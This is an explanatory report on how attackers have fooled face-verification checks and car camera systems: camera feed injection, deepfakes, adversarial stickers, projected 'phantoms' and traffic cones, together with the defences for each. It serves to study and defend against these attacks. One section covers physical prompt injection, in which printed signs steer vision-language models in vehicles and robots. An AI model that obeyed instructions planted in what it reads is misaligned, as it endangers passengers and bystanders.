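similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s numbers. The result is 1 for identical lists and usually close to 0 for strangers. The system accepts the selfie if the similarity is above a threshold, say 0.5. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors, but it also turns away more customers whose passport photo is nine years old.

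| Step | How an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|
| Capture | Hold a photo, screen or mask up to the camera, or replace the camera's output with prepared video |
| Liveness test | Animate a still photo so that it nods and blinks |
| Matching | Put the attacker's own face on the document or in the stored record |
| Decision | Change the result, if the phone decides and only reports to the server |

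In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake to the camera. A liveness test can look for the glare of a screen, the flatness of paper or the edge of a mask. Camera feed injection leaves no such traces, because no camera films the fake. The server receives a video that appears to come from the phone's camera. To catch the attack, the service has to find flaws in the video itself or verify that the phone is sending what its camera records.

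### The Chinese tax invoice fraud

The best-known malicious incident used camera feed injection. Chinese companies record payments with invoices issued through the State Taxation Administration, and they must pass an identity check to issue them. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a group, active since 2018, that used other people's identities to register a shell company and issue false invoices to clients.

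The group bought personal details and high-definition photos on the black market. They used an app to animate the photos so that the faces nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths. They then ran the check on an altered phone. When the tax system tried to turn on the camera, the phone left it off and supplied the prepared video instead. Such a phone cost 1,650 yuan, about $250, according to ID Tech Wire. The group did not need to know anything about the model, because the video showed the right face making the right movements.

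The South China Morning Post reports that the invoices had a value of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. MITRE (2023) describes this as "losses of over $77 million", but the tax lost on a false invoice is less than the invoice's value. A client can use the invoice to claim an expense that never occurred, which reduces its taxable profit. If clients pay 25% tax on their profits, the invoices could have cost the state at most 125 million yuan, about $19 million.

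The accounts also differ on who the suspects were. The South China Morning Post presents them as tax fraudsters. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on what appears to be the same case, describes specialists who made the face videos for the invoice sellers and were punished for misusing personal data. They had also helped other customers get past checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. If this version is right, closing the shell company would not have stopped the more dangerous business of making the videos.

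According to Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), police in the city of Hefei caught another group selling this service in April 2021. The group turned photos into videos of moving faces, partly for registering SIM cards, and charged 2 to 10 yuan per video. The photos needed for such videos cost even less. 颜, 闫 and 陈 (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？*, found a seller offering 20,000 sets of photos of people holding their identity cards at half a yuan per set.

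If these prices from separate cases are combined, someone who used one altered phone for 1,000 identities would have paid between 4 and 12 yuan for each, or less than $2. The trade has continued. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* attributes the rapid growth of deepfake fraud to such services for hire.

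### Fraudsters who used their own faces

Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California, using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. The state relied on a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants. According to the criminal complaint, he submitted forged driving licences and photos of himself in a curly wig (described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam*).

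According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, California approved dozens of the claims, which cost the state and federal governments a total of at least $3.4 million. The prison sentence also covered a separate business loan fraud.

A woman named Keyes also sent ID.me forged licences with photos of herself and her associates, KION reports. In Britain, Michael Cross and Fatima Ali put their own photos into genuine passports and uploaded matching selfies and videos. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Banking fraudster sentenced* puts the potential losses at about £178,000.

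A more accurate model would not have stopped these fraudsters, because the selfie and the document both show the fraudster's face and the liveness test correctly detects a living person. To catch them, the service has to compare the selfie with a photo that the applicant could not have altered, such as the one in the licensing office's records. This requires an agreement with each office, and it gives a private company access to a large collection of faces, which is a serious privacy risk.

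Even the stored photo may be false if someone inside the organisation can replace it. On a Hong Kong building site, staff replaced the registered faces of six workers with the face of one accomplice, who then scanned in for all six. *Eight months' jail for beating facial recognition system*, from the ICAC, the city's anti-corruption agency, reports that the scheme brought in over HK$250,000 in wages for people who were not working there. The site could have required a second employee to approve each new photo, or had the software flag any face registered under more than one name. Either measure would take little time or money on a site with a few hundred workers.

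### Generated faces in 2025 and 2026

Attackers no longer need a wig, because software can now put one person's face on another. In 2025 a man in Amsterdam opened dozens of accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which asks applicants for a picture of an identity document and a selfie. He altered pictures of his own face to resemble the people on the documents. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that some documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent a copy of their identity card for "verification".

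The man told the court that somebody else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. On 17 June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) gives the number of accounts as 47, one more than prosecutors had mentioned at the trial. He had to pay the bank a little over €13,000, which does not reflect the full harm, because criminals used the accounts to pose as a bank's helpdesk and scam people, among other things.

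In August 2026 police in Murcia, Spain, arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to obtain digital certificates in the names of 30 people. He has not been convicted. These certificates let their holders sign documents with legal force, so they are worth far more than a SIM card. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he changed his face during the live video check and built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of a genuine identity card. Face-swapping software normally sits between the camera and the program that receives the video, so this was probably also camera feed injection.

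Errors seem to have exposed both men. The Dutch fraud came to light when a woman's identity card arrived with a selfie of a man, and the Spanish suspect's software briefly failed and showed his real face. People who make fewer mistakes are less likely to appear in court reports, so the known cases probably make the method look clumsier than it is. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and methods of injecting video into a camera feed. Many of the tools were imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person in real time well enough to undermine a bank's checks.

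### Printed patches, hats and glasses

Research on adversarial examples has concentrated on a different kind of disguise, printed patterns worn on the head or face. In *AdvHat*, a 2019 laboratory demonstration, Komkov and Petiushko wore a printed colour sticker on a hat, just above the forehead. An algorithm had designed the pattern to lower the similarity between the wearer's face and their stored photo. Other researchers printed patterns on glasses frames, and some of these made a model misidentify the wearer as someone the researchers had chosen.

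A sticker that only hides the wearer's identity can't be used to open an account, because the bank requires a match. It could help someone on a watch list pass a camera unrecognized, but a guard at the entrance would notice a brightly patterned rectangle on a hat and can ask the visitor to take the hat off. A cap and a surgical mask attract less attention and don't require an algorithm.

Glasses that make the system mistake the wearer for another person are closer to what a fraudster needs. Nobody watches the applicant in person during a remote check, but the service keeps the picture, and a reviewer who opens it will see the strange frames. The service can also tell everyone to remove hats and glasses, though this causes some trouble for people who cannot read the screen without their glasses. The attacker has to design and print a new pattern for each victim, without knowing whether it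 will work on a model they have never seen. By comparison, an animated photo showed the victim's own face and cost as little as 2 yuan.

### Proof that the picture comes from a camera

The direct defence against camera feed injection is to check the phone. Many phones have a security chip with a secret key that the owner cannot extract. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a description of the running software. If the description shows an altered system, or the signature is missing, the server rejects the video. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature from an unaltered phone.

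This would have made the altered phone in the tax fraud much harder to use, if the alteration was in its software. An attacker can also interfere with the hardware. In 2019, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent presented a method of injecting video at the hardware level. If false video enters where the camera is connected, the phone's software is unaltered and the chip will confirm that it is. To prevent this, the camera would have to sign its own images, and an update cannot add that ability to existing phones. A signature also doesn't help if an unaltered phone films a good fake on a screen, so the service still needs a liveness test.

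The server should also make the final decision. If an app tests for liveness on the phone and sends only "passed", an attacker who controls the phone can send "passed" without any video. In *The Living Dead*, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) analysed 18 kits that Android developers use to add face recognition to their apps, and demonstrated attacks that did not involve deepfakes. Moving the test to the server uses more data and computing, but an attacker who controls only the phone cannot alter it there.

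### Unpredictable challenges

A prepared video works only if it shows the movements the service asks for. If the service picks three of four possible movements in a random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sequences, so a single prepared video succeeds about 4% of the time. But an attacker can prepare a short clip of each movement and play whichever one the service asks for. The service could respond by also asking the user to say numbers, or by flashing random colours on the phone's screen and checking how the face reflects them.

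Live face-swapping gets around most of this, because the attacker hears the request and carries it out. An unusual request, such as passing a hand slowly across the face, is more likely to make a weak tool fail, as the Spanish suspect's did, but it offers less protection against the best tools. Each extra movement also makes the check harder for people who are blind or deaf, cannot turn their heads, or have unsteady hands. A bank could save difficult requests for applications that already look suspicious.

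### What the tests measure

Buyers often rely on a supplier's test certificate, but it may cover only one of two kinds of attack. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, in which the attacker holds up paper, a screen or a mask to the camera. A product can do very well against these without anyone having tested it against injection attacks, which replace the camera feed. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, has covered injection since 2024, and a buyer should ask for evidence of testing against both standards.

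Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, independently tested deployed liveness services that leading cloud companies were selling to other businesses. Most were vulnerable to deepfakes, including some with defences designed to stop them. Both the services and the face-swapping tools have changed since, so the results are weak evidence about any particular product now.

If a laboratory makes 100 attempts to fool a product and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who spent $2,000 on 1,000 identities would get about 30 accounts. The test should also report how many genuine people the product rejected, because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

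### Limits on shared faces, phones and addresses

Frank on Fraud reports that Jaklitsch reused the same selfies and phone numbers, had benefit cards sent to a single flat, and wore the same sort of disguise whatever the age or sex of the person he was impersonating. ID.me's investigators eventually identified him and alerted the authorities. The state could have stopped most of the payments to that flat by holding back, say, the fourth claim from any one address until somebody had looked at it. This limit needs no machine learning, so the fraud was largely avoidable. However, it would also delay claims from shelters and shared houses, where many people who need benefits live.

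Comparing each new face with all earlier ones is harder because the number of false matches grows with the number of customers. If two strangers match once in a million comparisons, a service with 10 million customers would find about ten false matches for every honest applicant. Comparing the face only with the 1,000 earlier applications that are most similar in other ways, such as the phone, the address or the style of the document, would reduce this to about one false match per 1,000 applicants.

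A careful attacker can stay within a limit on attempts per device. Police found that the Spanish suspect had more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. If he spread his 38 attempts evenly, each device made only one or two. He also used stolen identities to register many of the lines in other people's names. A limit on attempts per face would have been more useful, since the same man sat in front of the camera every time, but the software was meant to hide that.

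### Keys and visits in person

Once a customer has an account, a bank can store a cryptographic key on the customer's phone or on a small separate device, and require a signature from that key for large transfers. The bank then does not have to depend on face recognition, because a scammer with a perfect video of the customer would still not have the key.

Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing bank customer, Li, who lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021 even though the transfer was supposed to require a face check. A caller posing as a police officer had already persuaded her to move her money to a new account. A security key might have stopped the scammers from acting without her, but the caller might have persuaded her to approve the next transfer as well. If the bank replaces lost keys after only a selfie, an attacker can also attack the replacement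 procedure instead of the key.

A key cannot establish who a new customer is, but the chip in a modern passport can help, because it contains a copy of the photo signed by the issuing state. A phone can read the chip, and the service can compare the selfie with the signed photo. Cross and Ali could change the printed photo but could not have signed a new one for the chip. This check does not work for applicants without such a passport, and it does not stop a criminal who has the victim's genuine passport and a convincing face swap.

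It is reasonable to require people to apply in person for a digital certificate or the right to issue tax invoices. An employee can tilt the identity card and look at the applicant directly, without face-swapping software in between. The tax authority could have required this in 2018 without any new technology. It would have taken each new company perhaps half a day, which is a small burden compared with 500 million yuan of false invoices, though a heavier one for companies far from a tax office. A visit does not stop an employee who takes bribes or a front man who applies under his own name.

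### People who cannot pass the check

Every stricter check excludes some honest people. An old phone may not have a security chip, and a person without a passport has no signed photo. Someone whose face has changed after an accident may fail the comparison repeatedly. A shop that wrongly rejects someone loses a customer, but an unemployment office that does so can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

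The office therefore needs another way to verify claimants who fail the face check. If it sends them all to a weaker online form, attackers will use that instead, and the check will no longer protect against them. An appointment with an employee avoids this but takes staff time. If 3% of a million claimants need 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work. The office could pay a first instalment so that claimants get some money while they wait for an appointment, but some of these payments will go to fraudsters.

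## How have the cameras of cars been fooled?

Researchers have designed printed patterns for road signs, as they have for hats and glasses, and a few have fooled cars that anyone can buy. A driving system has to steer or brake within about a second, which is too soon for an employee to check a doubtful picture first, as one could at a bank. The people who deliberately disrupted cars on public roads used traffic cones, which are simpler than printed patterns.

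### From the camera to the steering wheel

Most cars with cameras use them to assist a driver, for example by keeping the car in its lane or displaying the speed limit, while robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research team, reverse-engineered the software of a Tesla Model S. Its report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), describes how the car gets from camera images to steering commands. A program first adjusts the brightness range of the image. A large neural network then marks lanes, vehicles and other objects. Other software discards implausible results, combines the rest with results from earlier images, and adds them to a map of the car's surroundings. Finally, a controller finds the car's position on this map and sends commands to the steering.

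Other sensors can add to the map. Radar measures the distance of objects with radio waves, and lidar does so with laser light. Neither can fully replace the camera, because radar does not detect painted lines and measuring distance does not reveal the number printed on a flat speed limit sign. A stored road map can supply the speed limit and the direction of each lane if it is up to date.

### Stickers that made a false lane

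Keen Lab ran live tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from the car. They succeeded only with patches around the line so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, probably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines.

A model that recognises a lane from a few fragments can also detect one that isn't there. When researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the road at a junction. Autopilot treated the stickers as the continuation of the line on the car's right and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic.

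Tesla replied, in a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. That is fair for an attentive driver on an empty road, but at a busy junction the driver would have only a second or two to react, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

The researchers found that the steering decision depended only on the camera's lane recognition. A map showing the direction of each lane would have shown that the false lane led the wrong way. Such maps are expensive to keep current, and roadworks sometimes send traffic onto the other side of the road. If the camera and the map conflicted, the car could slow down and hand control to the driver, though this would cause some unnecessary interruptions near roadworks.

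### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar 18-month project by the security company McAfee. Its researchers used an algorithm to design stickers that misled their own sign recognition model, then tried them on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had Tesla's hardware pack 1 and Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. With four stickers on a 35 mph sign, the dashboard showed 85. The researchers removed the stickers one by one and still got 85. Eventually they needed only a strip of black tape, about 2 inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

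If the driver then double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee says the testers braked well before the cars had gained that much speed.

Mobileye responded that the altered sign would fool a human too. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but this doesn't show what number they would have read. Even someone who read 85 would know that it can't be right on a suburban street. Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix them on that generation of hardware. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera was not fooled in McAfee's limited tests, and by then new Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras.

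The attack would have failed if the car had refused to raise its speed automatically by more than, say, 20 mph because of one sign. Such a rule takes a few lines of code, though drivers would have to set the speed by hand on the few roads where the limit does rise that much. But stickers also made McAfee's own model read a 35 sign as 45, and no simple rule would catch that error.

Mobileye expects autonomous cars to check their cameras against other data, such as crowdsourced maps. If the map's limit is 35 and the camera reports 45, the car can obey the lower limit. The same rule works at roadworks, where a temporary sign shows a lower limit than the map. Attackers could still slow cars down, which is dangerous on a motorway, though usually less dangerous than speeding them up. If the map's limits come from passing cars with the same camera, their misreadings of the taped sign could also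 poison the map.

### Objects made of light

Attackers can also fool a car's camera with projected or displayed images, without touching the road or its signs. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) ran live tests with such images of people and signs, which they called "phantoms". When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 braked from 18 to 14 mph. They also inserted a stop sign for half a second into an advertisement on a television that stood in for a digital billboard, and a Model X with hardware 3 stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, gave false warnings about projected signs.

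In another test, projected lane lines made the Tesla turn towards oncoming traffic, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. A drone and a projector cost a few hundred dollars, and the projection leaves nothing for investigators to find. The researchers knew of no one who had used the attack to do harm.

Tesla declined to comment on the findings because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop sign feature. The researchers replied that they had not altered the functions that braked for the pedestrian or followed the false lanes. Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, a journalist's account of a call with Mobileye, reports that the company saw no vulnerability or flaw, since its system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. The journalist conceded that a device that only gives warnings can do little harm, but Mobileye apparently thought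 this standard of recognition was good enough for semi-autonomous cars too.

### When the sensors disagree

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had the car brake anyway, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". Such a policy protects real pedestrians. Suppose the camera misses one real pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 50, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone will miss one pedestrian in 50,000, while a car that brakes only when both do will miss about one in 48. Requiring both sensors to agree would defeat the projector, but it would make the car far more dangerous to real pedestrians.

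The researchers instead proposed a second check of the camera image, which needs no new sensor. Four small neural networks examine the light, surface, depth and surroundings of each detected object, and a further step combines their results to decide whether the object is real. In a laboratory demonstration with seven sign detectors, this reduced the success rate of phantom signs from between 81% and 99.7% to 0.01%. The check could also reject a real stop sign that is dirty or oddly lit, so a carmaker would have to test it on many real roads first.

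Checking consistency over time is simpler. A car could ignore any sign it has seen for less than a second, which would have excluded the one in the advertisement. Applying the same rule to people would endanger a child running into the road, because a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in a second. The rule is safer for signs, because drivers normally see them from a distance. An attacker could show the sign for longer, but more people would then notice it.

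### Signs on newer cars

McAfee and Nassi's group tested only a few products, as did *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), in which printed signs consistently misled one commercial system during real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was broader. It tested four cars from different popular brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year.

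The researchers recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a model. They designed each attack using two substitute models, because the makers keep their own models secret, and tested the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car. They drove past each altered sign three times.

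The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks made for one model were tried on another.

Part of the gap may come from how cars store signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. With such a car, an attacker needs to succeed only once to plant a false sign, but has to fool the model during the whole approach to hide a real one, since a single second of correct recognition is enough for the car to store it.

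Suppose the sign is in view for *m* seconds, the car needs one second to store it, and the attack has a chance *x* of working in each second. In this simple case, Wang and colleagues' formulas become

chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

If *x* is 80% and the sign is in view for five seconds, hiding it succeeds 33% of the time and planting one succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If *x* is 50%, the figures are 3% and 97%. The full formula, applied to real measurements, makes some published attacks look much weaker. Three attacks designed with full access to the model hid a stop sign in 48%, 57% and 87% of camera images on average. The researchers estimate that these attacks would succeed 5%, 7% and 45% of the time against a car with this kind of memory.

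Multiplying the chances is correct only if each second is independent of the others. A sticker that works at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 15, so the formula may overstate how hard hiding is. Memory also cannot explain all of the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it.

The test speed also matters. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding a sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach less than 1% of the time at 5 mph and about 41% of the time at 30 mph. The cars may therefore be easier to fool on an ordinary street than on the roof.

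The researchers did not try to make the four cars detect false signs, although their analysis suggests that this is the easier attack. A maker could reduce the risk by having the car delete a stored sign if the camera does not detect it again at closer range. The car would then sometimes delete a real sign because a lorry blocked the view. A map could also help, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition that they surveyed. They informed the makers of all four cars.

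### Written instructions on signs

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to decide what to do in unusual situations. Such a model can follow words on a poster as instructions, which makes the poster a prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the vehicle's text input.

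Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, built a program that first searches for the most effective wording and then adjusts the text's colour, size and position. It succeeded in 81.8% of the driving tests, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). These were laboratory demonstrations with photographs of real roads. The researchers also used printed signs to override the navigation of a small robot car in a university building. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely available InternVL. No vehicle in public use was tested, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the attack would affect cars now on the road.

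A car must obey some of the text it sees, so blanking out all text would be a poor defence. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's remedy checks whether text is relevant and genuine before the model acts on it, and it handled the advertisement correctly. A separate check could block any manoeuvre that would hit an object detected by lidar, whatever the signs say. This would prevent a collision but not a wrong turn, and it could make the car stop more often.

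### Cones on bonnets

In the summer of 2023, San Francisco had several hundred driverless cars, run mostly by Cruise and Waymo. A state regulator was about to decide whether both companies could carry paying passengers at all hours. In protest, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how a car switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times. Mission Local followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night in July. They reached their third and last target about 70 minutes after meeting.

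These incidents were malicious because the group set out to disable the cars, though its motive was political and its members checked that nobody was inside. They are the clearest case of people deliberately disrupting driverless cars on public roads. The cones may have had little effect on Cruise's fleet as a whole, as the company told Fortune (2023), but one stationary car can block a street. By August 2023 the city's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars obstructed rescue work.

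The activists did not need to know anything about the model; they only had to see how the car reacted. One of them told Disconnect that members had seen a cone on a driverless car at Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride. Neither company explained why the method worked. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have correctly recognised a cone and treated the way ahead as closed. In the second case, the model made no mistake, and robust training would not have helped.

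Researchers had described this kind of weakness the year before in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022). They looked for ways to make driving software stop unnecessarily, using only harmless-looking objects such as cardboard boxes or bicycles parked at the roadside. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told the US broadcaster NPR that the software can make a car as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious.

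The method was still in use in late 2026. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports on a man in Denver who stops his car in front of a Waymo, puts cones around it so that it stays there, and throws eggs at it. His car, a Toyota Corolla, is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival of Waymo. The incidents cost Waymo about $2,000 in total, according to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026). Prosecutors at first saw no crime because there was no damage, but later began collecting evidence of damage. One man with a car and some cones has been able to repeat the attack about 30 times, though this is a tiny problem for a company whose cars cover 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

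### A safe stop that anyone can trigger

Waymo can't simply make its cars less responsive to traffic cones. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Any passer-by can use a cone to hold in place a car that always stops for cones, but a car that ignores them may hit a road worker, which is much worse. It is therefore reasonable for the car to stop when in doubt.

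Lidar could show that a cone is on the bonnet, within the car's own outline, and therefore does not mark a closed road. The car could then move slowly to the kerb instead of staying where it stopped, provided its remaining sensors had a clear view. This would keep the street open, but the cone might slide off in front of a cyclist. It also would not help in Denver, where the cones stand on the road and a Corolla blocks the way.

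Remote help deals with more situations. An employee who sees the camera images can tell a prank from a building site and allow the car to drive around a cone, but can't remove a cone from the bonnet. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars were stuck until a technician came to reset them. If that takes half an hour, a protester who needs ten seconds per car can keep a team of technicians busy. Letting passengers or police officers remove the cone and restart the car would save most of this time, though a thief could try the same procedure.

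Stopping can also put a passenger in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless in a Waymo during an act of vandalism. A human driver might have reversed or driven off. A remote employee could order the car to do the same, but remote steering would create a new target for intruders. In a separate part of its Tesla research, Keen Lab had already broken into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability before it received the report. It is safer to let the employee choose a route and leave the car to check for people and obstacles, although a crowd around the car could still hold it there.

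## Do real attackers use the methods found in research papers?

Much of the research is about gradient-based attacks, in which a program calculates how to change an input. None of the malicious incidents described so far is known to have involved one.

Suppose a phishing detector gives the image of a web page a score of 0.9, where 1 means certain phishing. The gradient has one number for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became brighter. If the number is −2 for one pixel and 0.1 for another, brightening the first by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02, while brightening the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.001. The program brightens the first, darkens the second, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the score is low enough.

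The attacker needs the model's internals to calculate the gradient exactly. Without them, the attacker can calculate it on a substitute model, or estimate it by sending the target model many slightly different inputs and comparing the scores.

### What phishers did to their pages

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the records of a commercial phishing-page detector to find out whether criminals use methods from research papers. The detector uses image models to identify logos, compare pages and find login forms, and it sends uncertain pages to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

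Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages and judged whether each could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The detector had been uncertain about the rest because they looked unlike its training data, for example when a company had a new logo.

| What the phisher had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered the company name in the logo | 25 |
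| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the login words | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all interfere with optical character recognition, and a misspelling such as "Passwrd" hides a login form from software that looks for the usual word. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used image tricks like these for decades.

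Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer low-effort tactics that work, but they caution that they cannot prove how any particular page was made. A phisher may have guessed that blurring would help or used a program to find that out. Even if phishers had used such a program for all 100 pages, those pages would be only about 2% of the uncertain pages the researchers examined.

However, the study could have missed the most successful attacks. A page that the detector confidently accepted would never have reached the analysts, and a logo with faint noise would look normal in a screenshot. But these phishers had little chance to refine their pages by trial and error, because to get feedback they had to subscribe to the security company's product, open their own page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

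People disagree about how common adversarial examples are partly because they define them differently. Apruzzese and colleagues formally define an adversarial example as an altered input that the model classifies incorrectly, although it classifies the original correctly and the right answer has not changed. The alteration can be large and does not have to be calculated, so a phishing page with a blurred logo can qualify even if the phisher knows nothing about gradient-based methods.

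### Queries, days and expertise

The number of queries, or test inputs, was a poor measure of effort in the 2021 phishing contest. Contestants had to alter each of ten phishing pages, without changing how it looked, so that each of seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

By this measure, the fourth team's attack took 31 times as much effort as the winners'. But that team probably automated most of its queries, while the winners relied on expert knowledge of HTML.

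The 42 days are not a much better measure, because nobody outside the winning team knows how much of that time it spent working. The winners said they started only after seeing a rival's score of 343 queries, which the rival reached on day 41. Apruzzese and colleagues find this hard to believe, because the winners had already made a submission on day 31.

The winners first considered copying the detectors' models, but decided that this would take too many queries to win. Criminals are not ranked by how many queries they use, so they might prefer 10,000 automatic queries to weeks of expert work if the detector's owner does not limit queries. Some methods from research papers may therefore suit criminals better than the contest results imply.

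In a similar contest for malware in 2020, the winning defence stopped 77% of the malware submitted. It included a check for attackers who kept querying the detector. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by putting each malicious program inside another program.

### What researchers choose to study

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% focused on attacks rather than defences, and 89% considered only neural networks. While 63% ran their tests on images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, where attackers are active every day. More than a quarter did not mention economics.

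A researcher who wants to know what is possible has good reason to study a powerful attacker and a simple model, so the reviewers do not fault any single paper for doing this. But a field made up mostly of such studies cannot show what attackers usually do.

Researchers and practitioners argued about this on Twitter in July 2022. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the calculation in an attack takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious trait in common. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, one of the field's best-known researchers, replied that research on attacks exposes what models have failed to learn and helps make attacks harder.

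Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about criminals who attack thousands of computers, whereas many papers assume a patient attacker with a single target. A patient attacker would leave far fewer traces, so a security company's experience is better evidence about mass attacks than about rare, careful ones.

### What practitioners have seen

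*Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. When asked for details, only five (3.6% of the 139) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no usable details.

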